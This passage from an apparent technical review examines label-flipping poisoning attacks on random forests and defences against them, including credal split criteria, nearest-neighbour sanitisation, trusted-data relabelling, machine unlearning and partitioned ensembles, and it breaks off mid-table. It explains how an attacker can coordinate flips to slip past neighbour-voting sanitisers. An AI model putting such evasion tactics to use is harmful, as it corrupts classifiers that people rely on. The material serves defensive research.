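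Abellán and colleagues use a different criterion that treats the class shares in a node as uncertain. If n_c of a node's N examples belong to class c, that class's share can be anywhere from n_c/(N + s) to (n_c + s)/(N + s). The algorithm calculates entropy from the most evenly mixed shares that these intervals allow. With s = 1 and two classes, a child node with two positives and no negatives counts as two positives and one negative, so its entropy is 0.918 instead of zero. Adding one example makes little difference to a node of a thousand, so the criterion mainly discourages splits that produce small child nodes.

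In one of their examples, a node has nine instances of one class and four of the other. One feature would split it into groups of 2/2, 5/2 and 2/0, with an ordinary entropy gain of 0.118 (converted to base-2 logarithms). Under the new criterion, the gain is −0.023. The node's only other feature also has a negative gain, so the node becomes a leaf. Trees grown this way are called credal trees, after "credal set", the mathematical term for a set of possible probability distributions.

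Wilton and Ye tested all these criteria in forests of 100 trees with no minimum leaf size. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over their six two-class datasets, calculated from their results. Each of their results is an average over five noisy training sets.

| Split criterion | No noise | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | 92.5 | 90.8 | 87.8 | 82.9 | 72.1 |
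| Entropy | 92.5 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 83.4 | 73.1 |
| Misclassification | 85.2 | 85.2 | 85.0 | 84.3 | 81.4 |
| Negative exponential, tuned | 92.4 | 91.9 | 90.1 | 89.3 | 82.6 |
| Credal, s = 1 | 92.4 | 92.1 | 90.8 | 86.6 | 74.7 |

Entropy does at least as well as Gini, even though it lacks the guarantee. Noise of up to 30% barely affects trees grown with misclassification impurity, but this criterion lowers clean accuracy by seven points on average and by nearly 19 on Covertype. The negative exponential and credal criteria lose almost no accuracy without noise, and both do better than Gini at every noise rate.

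At noise levels up to 20%, most of their advantage comes from the Mushrooms dataset, where the Gini forest's accuracy falls from 100% to 86.0% while the negative exponential forest's stays at 99.5%. Over the other five datasets at 20% noise, the negative exponential criterion averages 88.2%, the same as Gini, and the credal criterion averages 89.0%. The tuned criterion has a clear lead only at 30% noise and above. Wilton and Ye mention a larger minimum leaf size as another effective way to stop growth early, but they didn't test it, so it is unclear whether a forest grown with their criterion does better than an ordinary forest with a well-chosen leaf size.

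Credal forests have been tested much more broadly. Abellán and colleagues compared three kinds of forest, each with 100 trees, on 100 datasets with randomly changed training labels. The first was an ordinary forest with entropy splits, the second used the credal criterion with s = 1, and the third used the credal criterion with a random s between 1 and 3.5 for each tree. Varying s makes the trees differ more, because it can change which feature a node splits on.

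| Forest | No noise | 5% noise | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0 | 83.0 | 81.9 | 77.8 | 72.6 |
| Credal, s = 1 | 84.9 | 84.0 | 83.1 | 79.6 | 74.6 |
| Credal, random s | 85.0 | 84.4 | 83.7 | 80.9 | 76.7 |

The version with random s is more accurate than the ordinary forest at every noise rate, even without added noise, and statistical tests support each difference. It still loses 8.3 points at 30% noise, compared with 11.4 for the ordinary forest, so Abellán and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that it solves the forest's problem of overfitting noisy labels.

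### Flips in one class only

The proof by Ghosh and colleagues assumes symmetric label flips, and they leave open the case of an attacker who flips only positive labels. For two classes and Gini impurity, this case can be worked out directly. Suppose the attacker flips a share α of the positives and β of the negatives, choosing at random within each class. If p is the original share of positive labels in a large node, the share after the attack is β + (1 − α − β)p. The Gini gain of a split is 2 · (n_left/n) · (n_right/n) · (p_left − p_right)², so the attack multiplies every gain by (1 − α − β)². The ranking of splits therefore stays the same if α + β is below one.

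The leaves are less robust. A large leaf now returns "positive" only if its true share of positives is above (½ − β)/(1 − α − β). If the attacker flips 40% of the positives and no negatives, that threshold is 83%, so a leaf with 80% positives gives the wrong answer however many examples it holds. On Musk2, a 10% poisoning rate is enough to flip about 65% of the musks. Even if the attacker chose those musks at random, most labels in a large leaf containing only musks would be wrong.

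Wilton and Ye tested noise of 10% in one class and 30% in the other. The Gini forests lost 6.8 points on average, compared with 4.6 under symmetric noise of 20%. The loss with misclassification impurity rose from 0.2 points to 3.7, as expected, since this measure depends on which class has the majority. With noise of 20% in one class and 40% in the other, its accuracy on a two-class version of the CIFAR-10 photographs dropped from 79.0% to 60.6%, close to the 60% that always answering "animal" would have scored.

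### Flips that an attacker chooses

An attacker who chooses which labels to flip, as with Timber, can concentrate the flips in one region of the data. The noise rate then differs between a node and its children, so the constant in the Gini calculation no longer cancels and a different split can score best.

Larger leaves may help an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. In a fixed tree whose leaves are all pure and hold one example each, flipping 10% of the labels reverses 10% of the leaves. If the leaves are large, flipping just over half the labels in a leaf reverses it, so the same number of flips can reverse leaves that hold nearly 20% of the training data. Flipping 10% of the labels at random would almost never reverse a leaf of 51 examples. The success of larger leaves against random flips is therefore no evidence that they work against chosen ones. This calculation ignores the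 forest's vote and the effect of flips on the splits, so it doesn't show that larger leaves are worse in practice.

Ghosh and colleagues, Abellán and colleagues, and Wilton and Ye all flipped labels at random, so their experiments don't test these methods against flips chosen by an attacker. *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (2025) includes both adversarial and random noise, at rates of 10% and 20%, but it compares its boosting method with other boosting methods, not with forests. The missing test would be easy to run, at least for leaf size, since it needs only Timber and an ordinary forest with a different minimum leaf size.

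## Finding and correcting wrong labels before training

Label sanitisation finds and corrects wrong labels before training, so it works with any learning algorithm. Trees with large leaves or cautious split criteria instead leave wrong labels in the training set and rely on the correct ones to outvote them. Because a flipped label looks like any other, sanitisation requires separate evidence of what the label should be, usually from similar examples.

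### Voting by nearest neighbours

Several later studies reuse a method from Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*. For each training example, the algorithm does the following:

1. It finds the k other training examples closest to it, normally by Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences between their features).
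2. It finds the most common label among these neighbours and the share of them that carry it.
3. If that share is at least a threshold η, set between 0.5 and 1, it gives the example that label. Otherwise the example keeps its own.

The defender can repeat the whole pass until no label changes.

Suppose an invented spam filter uses two features, the number of links and the number of exclamation marks in a message, with k = 5 and η = 0.6. A spam message with 8 links and 6 exclamation marks has the flipped label "ordinary". Its five nearest neighbours are at (7, 6), (8, 5), (9, 7), (6, 6) and (8, 8). Four of them are labelled "spam", a share of 0.8, which is above η, so the algorithm changes the message's label back to "spam".

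A shop's newsletter with 4 links and 3 exclamation marks, correctly labelled "ordinary", lies where the two classes meet. Its neighbours at (5, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 4) are spam, and those at (3, 3) and (3, 2) are ordinary mail. The share of spam is 0.6, which reaches the threshold, so the algorithm wrongly changes the newsletter's label to "spam".

A threshold of 0.8 would have left the newsletter's label unchanged and still corrected the spam message's label. The next table shows the calculated effect of the threshold after one pass with five neighbours. It covers a region away from the boundary, where all examples truly belong to the same class and an attacker has flipped 20% of the labels at random.

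| Threshold η | Flipped labels repaired | Correct labels changed | Wrong labels afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 94.2% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 0.8 | 73.7% | 0.7% | 5.8% |
| 1.0 | 32.8% | 0.03% | 13.5% |

The first two thresholds leave the same share of wrong labels, 5.8%. At 0.8, an example's own label in effect counts as a sixth vote that also breaks ties, which prevents as many errors as it causes. A five-example leaf has the same error at the same noise rate, because it averages labels as the neighbours' vote does.

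Paudice and colleagues tested the defence on three two-class datasets: breast cancer, Spambase, and the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST. They trained a linear classifier on 100 examples and used a greedy attack to choose which labels to flip. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the attack multiplied the classifier's error by 2.8 on breast cancer, 6.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on Spambase. With the defence, the error stayed close to its clean level on breast cancer and Spambase and rose very slightly on MNIST. Without an attack, the defence made the classifier slightly less accurate.

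These experiments set η to 0.5. With two classes, the more common label among the neighbours always has at least half the votes, so the algorithm replaced every label with its neighbours' majority. In separate tests on breast cancer data, higher thresholds weakened the defence under attack but gave slightly better results when there was no attack. The best number of neighbours, k, was larger when many labels were wrong than when most were right. Paudice and colleagues chose k using another 100 examples whose labels the attacker could not change, so even this method relied on some trusted data.

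None of this shows how well a forest would perform. Random flips are scattered, so voting among the trees can often cancel their effect, but the sanitiser's own mistakes cluster along the boundary between classes. Trees trained on those mistakes will tend to make the same errors there, which voting can't correct.

### Where the vote goes wrong

The method assumes that a flipped example sits among correctly labelled ones. Paudice and colleagues expected this to hold for an aggressive attacker, who would flip labels far from the decision boundary to do the most harm. They left coordinated label flips to future work.

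An attacker can keep wrong labels from being corrected by flipping a few neighbouring examples together. With five neighbours and a threshold of 0.6, four flipped spam messages that are one another's nearest neighbours all keep their wrong labels, because each has the other three among its five neighbours. At a threshold of 0.8, three flipped messages are enough. In a training set of 1,000 examples, a 10% poisoning rate allows 25 groups of four. Any correctly labelled spam message with three members of such a group among its neighbours is also relabelled "ordinary", and further passes can spread the error to more messages.

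An attacker who flips labels in only one class may not need to coordinate the flips. Suppose an attacker on Musk2 uses a 10% poisoning rate to relabel 65% of the musks, picked at random, and each musk's five neighbours are also musks. Replacing each label with the majority label among those neighbours would then raise the share of mislabelled musks from 65% to 76%.

The algorithm also changes some correct labels where classes overlap. Paudice and colleagues accept this, but expect it to change a similar fraction in each class, so that the errors roughly balance. That holds only if the classes are about equally common in the overlap. Suppose that 30% of the examples in a region are positive and 70% negative, and that distance does not help separate them. Five neighbours then have a positive majority 16% of the time, so the algorithm relabels 84% of the positives and only 16% of the negatives.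 A forest trained on the original labels might have found a feature that identifies those positives, but relabelling removes most of the evidence for it. This may be why, when Calzavara and colleagues tried the method on forests poisoned by Timber, it restored nearly all the lost performance only on Breast-Cancer, where a single split already separates the classes well.

Distance can be misleading, particularly in tables that mix different kinds of measurement. Suppose one loan applicant is 25 with an income of €30,000, a second is 60 with €30,100, and a third is 26 with €30,500. The Euclidean distance from the first to the second is 106, and from the first to the third 500, so the first applicant is closer to someone 35 years older than to someone one year older who earns €500 more. Trees don't have this problem, because each split compares one feature with a threshold, and the feature's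 unit doesn't matter.

Dividing each feature by its standard deviation puts the features on the same scale, but it doesn't remove irrelevant ones. Suppose one feature separates two classes by three standard deviations and another 100 carry no information. The expected squared distance between two examples is 202 if they belong to the same class and 211 if they don't, but individual squared distances have a standard deviation of about 28. Many of an example's nearest neighbours will therefore come from the wrong class, whereas a tree could separate most of the examples with one split on the useful feature. Other distances, such as the Hamming distance mentioned by Paudice and colleagues (the number of features on which two examples differ), also give an irrelevant feature the same weight as a useful one.

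### Taking labels from trusted data

Neighbours with flipped labels can't outvote correctly labelled ones if all the neighbours come from data the attacker never reached. Anisetti and colleagues list two defences under dataset strengthening for forests. Both take neighbours only from such trusted data, but only one of them defends a forest.

*Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System* (Shahid, Imteaj and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that relabels training data using a smaller trusted set. The study used a public dataset of smartphone sensor readings from 30 volunteers who walked, climbed and descended stairs, sat, stood and lay down. It treated between 5% and 25% of the training data as trusted, on the grounds that a developer can film a few volunteers and check their labels. For each remaining example, the algorithm finds the nearest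 trusted examples and substitutes their most common label. It has no threshold, so it ignores the example's original label. Measured on trusted data, the substitute labels were right more than 90% of the time at every size of trusted set, and more often with larger sets.

The forest had a clean accuracy of 92%. The table gives accuracy in per cent at each poisoning rate, where the defence uses nine neighbours. The last two rows are for a single tree without the defence.

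| Labels flipped | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, no defence | 92 | 84 | 80 | 56 | 45 | 35 | 27 |
| Forest, with defence | 92 | 92 | 91 | 89 | 90 | 89 | 88 |
| One tree, measured | 83 | 65 | 63 | 35 | 27 | 21 | 18 |
| One tree, calculated | 85 | 82 | 78 | 74 | 69 | 65 | 61 |

The defence appears to recover 61 points at a 30% poisoning rate, but the undefended accuracy is so low that it is hard to believe. Anisetti and colleagues classify the attack as one that selects its examples strategically. With the experiment's settings, however, it stops after a single random draw and gives each chosen example a random wrong label. The calculated row applies the earlier formula for a fully grown tree to six classes, starting from the tree's clean accuracy of 86%. The formula predicts about 61% accuracy at a 30% rate, but the tree scored 18%, close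 to guessing. A similar calculation for Covertype came within two points of the measured results. Ten-class forests on MNIST also lost less than a point at a 20% rate, compared with 47 points here. Something in the experiment probably did more damage than the stated poisoning rates suggest, and this inflates the apparent benefit of the defence.

With the defence, accuracy falls from 92% to 88% as the share of flipped labels rises from 1% to 30%. It should stay the same if the algorithm replaces every untrusted label, because the attacker's flips then can't affect the result. The experiment may have relabelled only the flipped examples, so that a higher rate meant more substitute labels. A real defender could not do that without already knowing which labels were wrong.

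The obvious comparison, with a forest trained only on the defender's trusted data, is also missing. The untrusted examples contribute their features but no label information of their own, so it isn't clear that relabelling them adds much.

The other listed defence, from *On Defending Against Label Flipping Attacks on Malware Detection Systems* (Taheri, Javidan and colleagues, 2019), uses a random forest only as a component, to rank features. Some tests keep only the top 300. The classifier being defended is a convolutional neural network, which applies small learned filters along its input. The paper describes Android apps by their permissions, calls to system functions, or intents (messages that ask another component to do something). The apps come from three collections: Drebin, with 118,505 apps; Contagio, with 11,960 malicious and 16,800 harmless ones; and Genome, with about 1,200 malicious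 ones.

The attack has no fixed poisoning rate. It divides the training apps into two clusters and gives each app a silhouette value, which runs from −1 to 1 and is low when the app fits the other cluster better than its own. It then flips the label of every app with a value of zero or below, so the number of flips depends on the data. The paper doesn't report that number, so its results can't be compared with those of attacks at a stated rate.

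Both defences learn from a validation set with unaltered labels, which makes up 20% of the data and is a third the size of the training set. The first, label-based semi-supervised defence (LSD), chooses each training app's label by majority vote among four candidates. Two come from label propagation and label spreading, methods that link similar apps in a network and pass labels along the links from trusted apps to the others. The third comes from a neural network trained on the trusted apps, and the fourth is the app's existing label in the training data.

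The second defence, clustering-based semi-supervised defence (CSD), also trains a neural network on the trusted apps and uses it to relabel the training set. It then adds the training apps to the trusted set one at a time and recalculates four measures of how well the labels match the clusters. If the measures change by less than 0.1 in total, it accepts the new label. As printed, this check seems too weak to reject anything. One of the measures, the Rand index, is the share of pairs of apps on which two groupings agree, and adding one app to the 5,752 trusted apps in Contagio can change it by at most 0.0003. The corrections must therefore come mostly from the neural network.

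Attacks on intents did the most harm, lowering accuracy by more than 20 points. The table gives the percentage of malware that the classifier missed when it used all the intent features.

| Dataset | Attack, no defence | Nearest neighbours | LSD | CSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 49.2 | 39.1 | 10.2 | 2.0 |
| Contagio | 45.8 | 35.1 | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| Genome | 45.2 | 41.8 | 7.3 | 1.1 |

With all features, CSD averaged about 95% accuracy on Drebin, 97.6% on Contagio and 98.5% on Genome, compared with 80%, 79% and 77% for the nearest-neighbour method. Taheri and colleagues attribute the gap to that method's weakness where classes overlap. But their nearest-neighbour defence used only the poisoned training labels, while LSD and CSD had thousands of correct labels on the larger datasets, so much of the gap may come from the trusted data. As with the activity sensors, the results include no classifier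 trained on the trusted data alone, and they don't show how well LSD or CSD would protect a random forest.

Nearest-neighbour defences are still in use. *Trust Under Siege* (2025) studies false labels in Android malware detection and evaluates a variant called Deep k-NN. Its detectors include random forests of 300 trees.

### Judging examples by their effect

A defender can also look for examples that make the model worse. The influence of a training example is the change in the model's predictions, or in its error on other data, when that example is left out. Measuring it directly requires retraining the model without each example in turn, which means 10,000 times for 10,000 examples. Gradients give a fast approximation for many other models but not for trees, so *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) adapts the estimates to tree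 ensembles. Its experiments cover four implementations of boosted trees but no random forests, and the results may not carry over to random forests because their trees are grown independently.

Influence is better than a fixed distance at reflecting how the model uses the features, but it still requires trusted data. If the labels used to measure the error are also poisoned, a flipped example can appear helpful. Groups of flips are hard to detect too. In a leaf with seven flipped labels and four correct ones, removing any single flipped example still leaves a wrong majority of six to four, so each one appears to have no effect on the leaf's prediction.

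A defender who finds a suspicious label can change it, delete the example or leave it alone. Suppose there are two classes and a share q of the suspicious labels are wrong. Changing a label then adds a correct vote with probability q and a wrong vote otherwise, an average of 2q − 1 net correct votes. Leaving it alone gives an average of 1 − 2q, and deletion gives zero. Changing the labels is therefore best if q is more than half, and leaving them alone is best if it is less. Deletion makes more sense with several classes, when the defender may know that a label is wrong but not which one is right.

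### Deleting examples from a trained forest

Deleting bad examples before training takes no extra computation. If the defender discovers them later, the simplest remedy is to retrain the forest without them. Machine unlearning aims to reach the same result with less work. Researchers developed it mainly for privacy laws that let people ask a company to delete their data.

*Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* (Brophy and Lowd, 2020) describes the Data Removal-Enabled (DaRE) forest, which is designed for deleting training examples. It stores label counts at each node and records the training examples in each leaf. To delete an example, the algorithm follows its path through each tree, updates the counts and checks whether the chosen splits are still the best. It regrows a sub-tree only where a split has to change, much as Timber does when it tests a label flip.

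DaRE places completely random splits near the top of each tree because regrowing takes the most computation there. These splits ignore the labels, so they rarely have to change when an example is deleted. Further down, DaRE considers only a random sample of thresholds for each feature, so fewer alternatives could become better than the current split after a deletion. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) explains that each tree also trains on all the data instead of a bootstrap sample, and that the method is exact, meaning that deletion removes an example's influence as completely as retraining would.

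On 13 real two-class datasets and one artificial one, DaRE typically deleted an example 100 to 10,000 times faster than retraining, with predictive performance less than 1% lower. Those speeds suit occasional deletions better than cleaning up after a large attack. If 1,000 of 10,000 training examples are poisoned, deleting them one at a time would take 0.1 to 10 times as long as one full retraining. DaRE could be more useful for finding bad examples. Measuring the influence of all 10,000 by deleting each in turn would take as long as 1 to 100 retrainings instead of 10,000, not counting the time to restore the forest after each test.

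*HedgeCut* (2021) reduces the delay further. According to *FUTURE* (2025), a later paper on unlearning in tree ensembles, HedgeCut identifies during training which splits would stay the same after a limited number of deletions, so it can remove examples quickly without reconsidering those splits. An attack that alters several per cent of the data may require more deletions than this limit allows.

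A person making a privacy request identifies the data to delete, but after a poisoning attack the defender has to find the bad labels, and neither DaRE nor HedgeCut can tell a flipped label from a correct one. Fast deletion helps most when the defender can use evidence from outside the training set to trace the bad labels to their source. For example, an email provider that discovers a rogue mailbox can delete every report sent from it, whether or not the labels looked suspicious.

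## Training separate forests on separate parts of the data

In Anisetti and colleagues' partitioned ensemble, each forest trains on its own part of the data, and the forests then vote. This limits how many forests each wrong label can affect, even when the defender can't tell which labels are wrong. Earlier ensembles of this kind mostly used neural networks, and some contained more than 1,000 models. Anisetti and colleagues wanted a defence that used less computation, so they tested between 3 and 21 forests, always an odd number, which rules out ties between two classes.

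### How the method divides the data

With N as the number of forests, the method works as follows:

1. It joins the feature values of each training example into a string. An example with features 0, 10, 15, 0 and 1 becomes 0101501.
2. It applies a hash function, which turns a string into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same string.
3. It divides that number by N and uses the remainder to put the example into one of N groups.
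4. It deals out each group like a pack of cards, one example at a time, to N training sets.
5. It trains one random forest on each training set.
6. To classify a new example, it collects one vote from each forest and returns the majority label.

In an ensemble of three forests, each example is assigned to a group by the remainder when its hash is divided by 3, with a remainder of 0 meaning the first group. The hash of 0101501 leaves a remainder of 1, so this example goes into the second group.

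Earlier methods usually train one model on each group, without dealing, but the groups vary in size by chance. Splitting the 1,628 training examples of Musk2 into 21 groups would give an average of 78 examples per group, with a standard deviation of about 9. Dealing gives every forest about the same number of examples.

The string doesn't include the label, so flipping a label never moves an example to a different forest, but changing a feature usually does. The altered example moves to another group, and the examples that come after it in both groups may also move to different forests. One altered feature can therefore change several training sets, which matters for proofs about how many altered examples a vote can withstand.

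### Why separate forests help

If an attacker flips labels at random, every part of the data has the same expected poisoning rate. Suppose the attacker flips 20% of the 2,901 training labels in Spambase, and the defender uses 21 forests. Each forest receives about 138 examples, of which about 28 have the wrong label. That is still 20%, give or take about three percentage points by chance. Splitting the data reduces the number of poisoned examples per forest but not their expected proportion, although Anisetti and colleagues suggest that the proportion falls too. The gain therefore can't come from cleaner training data.

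A more likely explanation is that each wrong label affects a smaller share of the votes, because it is used to train only one forest in N, compared with about 63% of the trees in a single forest. This is an inference from the sampling, not a finding of the paper.

A simplified model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each fully grown tree gives a new example the label of the most similar training example in its own sample. In a single forest, the most similar example of all is in about 63% of the samples, so its label alone decides the majority vote, and flipping it makes the forest wrong. In the ensemble, each forest relies on the most similar example in its own part. The forests thus rely on N different examples, and the vote is wrong only if more than half of those have flipped labels. If all N truly belong to the same class, the earlier formula for a leaf of n examples gives the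 chance of a wrong vote:

| Poisoning rate | Single forest | 3 forests | 9 forests | 21 forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.09% | under 0.001% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 35% | 35% | 28.2% | 17.2% | 7.7% |

Real forests lose less than this because their trees use different features, so the training example that counts as most similar varies from tree to tree. At a 35% poisoning rate, the average measured losses over the four datasets are 20.0 points for a single forest, 12.4 for three forests, 5.7 for nine and 4.2 for 21. As in the model, the loss shrinks as the number of forests grows.

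In the model, the ensemble is less accurate on clean data because N examples decide the vote, rather than only the most similar one. These examples come from a wider area, and near the boundary between classes some of them belong to the other class. Large leaves involve the same trade-off because they also average over more examples.

If this explanation is right, a defender might get much of the benefit from one forest. On Spambase with 20% of labels flipped, Ghosh and colleagues' forest with at least 50 examples per leaf scored 91.5%, and nine partitioned forests scored 91.9%, although the two groups prepared the data differently. A defender could also give each tree in an ordinary forest a smaller sample. If each tree drew one twenty-first as many examples as usual, a flipped label would reach about 5% of the trees, about the same share as in an ensemble of 21 forests. Anisetti and colleagues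 tested neither larger leaves nor smaller samples, so their results don't show that the partition itself is necessary.

Voting also cancels only the mistakes that differ between forests. If an attacker flips the labels of 65% of the musks in Musk2, about 65% of the musks in each forest's training set will have the wrong label. In the simplified model, a vote among nine forests would then raise the share of misclassified musks from 65% to 83%. The hash doesn't protect against flips concentrated in one region either, because it scatters that region's examples across all the forests, so each forest's training data has about the same share of wrong labels there.

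### Accuracy under random label flips

The experiments used the same four balanced datasets and the same random flips as the tests of an undefended forest. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Forests | Clean | 10% flipped | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 1 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 80.5 | 75.8 | 69.5 |
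| | 3 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 88.3 | 89.2 | 86.9 | 80.2 | 75.7 |
| | 9 | 90.2 | 90.7 | 90.0 | 89.2 | 87.8 | 84.6 | 80.5 |
| | 21 | 88.2 | 89.0 | 88.6 | 87.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| Android malware | 1 | 98.8 | 96.5 | 94.4 | 92.2 | 87.7 | 82.8 | 76.3 |
| | 3 | 98.5 | 98.1 | 97.6 | 96.7 | 94.2 | 91.4 | 84.0 |
| | 9 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 96.8 | 96.2 | 93.7 |
| | 21 | 97.1 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 97.3 | 96.9 | 96.5 | 96.2 |
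| Spambase | 1 | 94.9 | 91.7 | 90.1 | 88.8 | 86.8 | 84.1 | 77.5 |
| | 3 | 93.4 | 93.1 | 92.9 | 91.8 | 90.0 | 87.6 | 83.8 |
| | 9 | 91.4 | 91.5 | 91.9 | 91.9 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 89.3 |
| | 21 | 90.1 | 90.5 | 90.7 | 90.9 | 91.3 | 90.1 | 90.2 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1 | 69.9 | 68.1 | 66.7 | 63.9 | 60.6 | 54.2 | 52.3 |
| | 3 | 68.8 | 68.5 | 67.1 | 62.3 | 63.0 | 61.0 | 58.6 |
| | 9 | 66.8 | 65.4 | 67.0 | 68.4 | 64.4 | 63.3 | 60.3 |
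| | 21 | 67.6 | 66.2 | 65.4 | 65.3 | 64.0 | 65.0 | 58.3 |

The ensemble helps most under heavy poisoning. At a 35% rate, three forests are 6 to 8 points more accurate than one on every dataset. On Android malware, 21 forests are almost 20 points more accurate than one and lose less than a point of accuracy to the poisoning. That dataset is the largest, so each of the 21 forests has about 553 training examples. On the retinopathy data, each has about 41, and the 21 forests are only 6 points more accurate than one.

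Without an attack, every ensemble in the table is less accurate than the single forest. With three forests, accuracy falls by between 0.3 and 1.5 points. With 21, it falls by 3.7 points on Musk2, 1.7 on Android malware, 4.8 on Spambase and 2.3 on retinopathy. The size of each part does not fully explain the differences between datasets, since Spambase loses the most accuracy even though its parts are larger than those of Musk2 and retinopathy.

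Some of the variation is noise, so differences of one or two points on the small retinopathy test set mean little. On clean data, 13 forests scored 65.6% while 15 scored 68.2%. The ensemble of nine forests scored higher with 20% of the labels flipped than with none.

### Where the ensemble starts to pay

An ensemble is worth using against an attack only if it is more accurate than a single forest trained on the same poisoned data. With 10% of the labels flipped on Spambase, a single forest scores 91.7%. An ensemble of three forests scores 93.1%, but an ensemble of 21 scores 90.5%, which is worse than using no defence.

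The next table gives estimates of the break-even rate, the poisoning rate at which an ensemble becomes as accurate as the single forest. The estimates are linear interpolations between the measured accuracies.

| Dataset | 3 forests | 9 forests | 21 forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 4% | 4% | 9% |
| Android malware | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| Spambase | 5% | 10% | 13% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 7% | 14% | 17% |

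Estimates below 10% are probably a little low. Anisetti and colleagues took no measurements between 0% and 10%, and the single forest's losses grow faster than the poisoning rate, so the forest should lose less than half as much at 5% as at 10%. The retinopathy row is the least reliable, because the single forest overtakes the ensemble of three again at a 20% poisoning rate.

If realistic attacks do not exceed 10%, as Calzavara and colleagues assume, using 21 forests against random flips would never be worthwhile on Spambase or retinopathy, and using three would be worthwhile only in the upper part of that range.

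The best number of forests rises with the severity of the attack. Averaged over the four datasets, accuracy is highest with one forest when there are no flips, five at a 10% flip rate, nine at 20% and 15 at 35%. A defender has to choose the number before knowing the rate. Using five forests instead of one lowers average clean accuracy by 1.5 points and raises average poisoned accuracy by 1.7 points at a 10% rate, 3.6 at 20% and 9.3 at 35%. If the only possibilities are no attack and a 10% attack, five forests raise expected accuracy only if the attack has at least a 48% chance of happening, compared with 14% if the possible attack is at 35%.

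### What Δ hides

Anisetti and colleagues judge robustness mainly by Δ, which compares each configuration with its own clean accuracy. They report an average Δ of −1.4 points for the ensembles and −9.2 for the single forest (−9.8 in their tables). Δ therefore does not reflect whether an ensemble was less accurate than the single forest before the attack.

On Spambase at a 10% poisoning rate, Δ is −3.2 points for the single forest, −0.3 for three forests and +0.4 for 21. Ranked by Δ, 21 forests come first and the single forest last. Ranked by accuracy on the poisoned data, three forests come first and 21 come last. The advantage of an ensemble over a single forest can be written as

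advantage = Δ(ensemble) − Δ(single) − loss of clean accuracy

For 21 forests on Spambase, this gives 0.4 + 3.2 − 4.8 = −1.2 points. The ensemble avoids the damage from poisoning, but it loses more accuracy than that even without poisoning.

The averages over all four datasets at a 10% rate show the same thing:

| Forests | Clean accuracy (%) | Poisoned accuracy (%) | Δ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
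| 1 | 88.9 | 86.2 | −2.7 |
| 3 | 88.0 | 87.3 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 87.3 | 87.8 | +0.5 |
| 9 | 86.6 | 86.4 | −0.2 |
| 21 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 0.0 |

An ensemble of 21 forests appears immune to the attack, but on average it is slightly less accurate than the undefended forest. Its 0.4-point gain on Spambase amounts to only three of the 725 test emails.

Anisetti and colleagues report both figures for every configuration, which makes this comparison possible. They warn that an oversized ensemble lowers accuracy.

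### Why the ensemble only costs accuracy when features change

Anisetti and colleagues also tested the ensembles against the random feature changes that hardly affect a single forest. The average Δ is −0.4 points for the single forest and slightly worse for the ensembles, at −0.5.

The ensemble also becomes less accurate as it grows. When the number of forests rises from three to 21, average accuracy over these attacks falls by 3.8 points on Musk2, 2.9 on retinopathy, 2.8 on Spambase and 1.5 on Android malware.

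Anisetti and colleagues explain this by the size of the training sets. Each forest learns from only 1/N of the data, which lowers its accuracy whether or not there is an attack. The vote can recover more than that loss when an attacker flips labels, but not when the attack does almost no damage. Their results on clean data support this explanation. Going from three forests to 21 lowers clean accuracy by an average of 2.2 points, so most of the average fall of 2.8 points under these attacks would have happened anyway.

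A defender who expects only random changes to features should therefore keep the single forest. This result may not hold against an attacker who designs the changes to mislead the forests.

### Assigning examples by estimated risk

The hash spreads wrong labels evenly because it doesn't identify them. In 2025, Bena and colleagues, who had all worked on the earlier ensemble, tried to replace the hash with an estimate of how likely each example is to be poisoned. Their method uses the estimate only to decide which model in the ensemble trains on which examples, and doesn't change or delete any labels.

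The method calculates three indicators for each example:

- **Boundary:** the distance from a straight boundary between the classes, which a linear support vector machine draws.
- **Neighbourhood:** the average distances to nearby examples with the same label and with the other label, among the 50 nearest in the same cluster.
- **Position:** the distances to the centre of the example's own class and to the centre of the other class.

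An example near the boundary, far from its own class or close to the other class counts as riskier. A threshold turns each of these three indicators into 1 (risky) or 0. The method then combines the values using either Count, which adds them up to give a score from 0 to 3, or Max, which gives a score of 1 if any indicator is 1.

The examples can also be assigned by risk, using either Round-robin or Sink. Round-robin divides the examples at each risk level evenly among the models, so each model gets a similar share of risky ones. Sink sends all examples with the highest risk score to one model and distributes the rest evenly among all the models. If the indicators are right, Sink confines many of the wrong labels to a model with a single vote and leaves the others with cleaner data, which assignment by hash can't do.

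### Tests of the risk-based ensemble

Bena and colleagues used balanced versions of Musk2 and Spambase, with poisoning rates from 2% to 11% and ensembles of 3 to 33 models. Both of their attacks flip only positive labels (musk or spam). One flips the positives closest to a linear boundary between the classes, and the other flips those closest to the centre of the opposite class. The attacker doesn't know the victim's model or adapt to the defence.

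The experimenters measured recall, the share of actual positives a model finds, because these attacks reduce it most. Without poisoning, the undefended model's recall was 0.94 on Musk2 and 0.92 on Spambase. Its average recall across both datasets and both attacks was 0.88 at a 2% poisoning rate and 0.70 at 11%.

In the first experiment, the defender knew exactly which examples the attacker had altered. This tests the assignment of examples separately from the quality of the indicators. The figures are average recall on the poisoned datasets.

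| Treatment of the altered examples | Musk2 | Spambase |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended single model | 0.793 | 0.804 |
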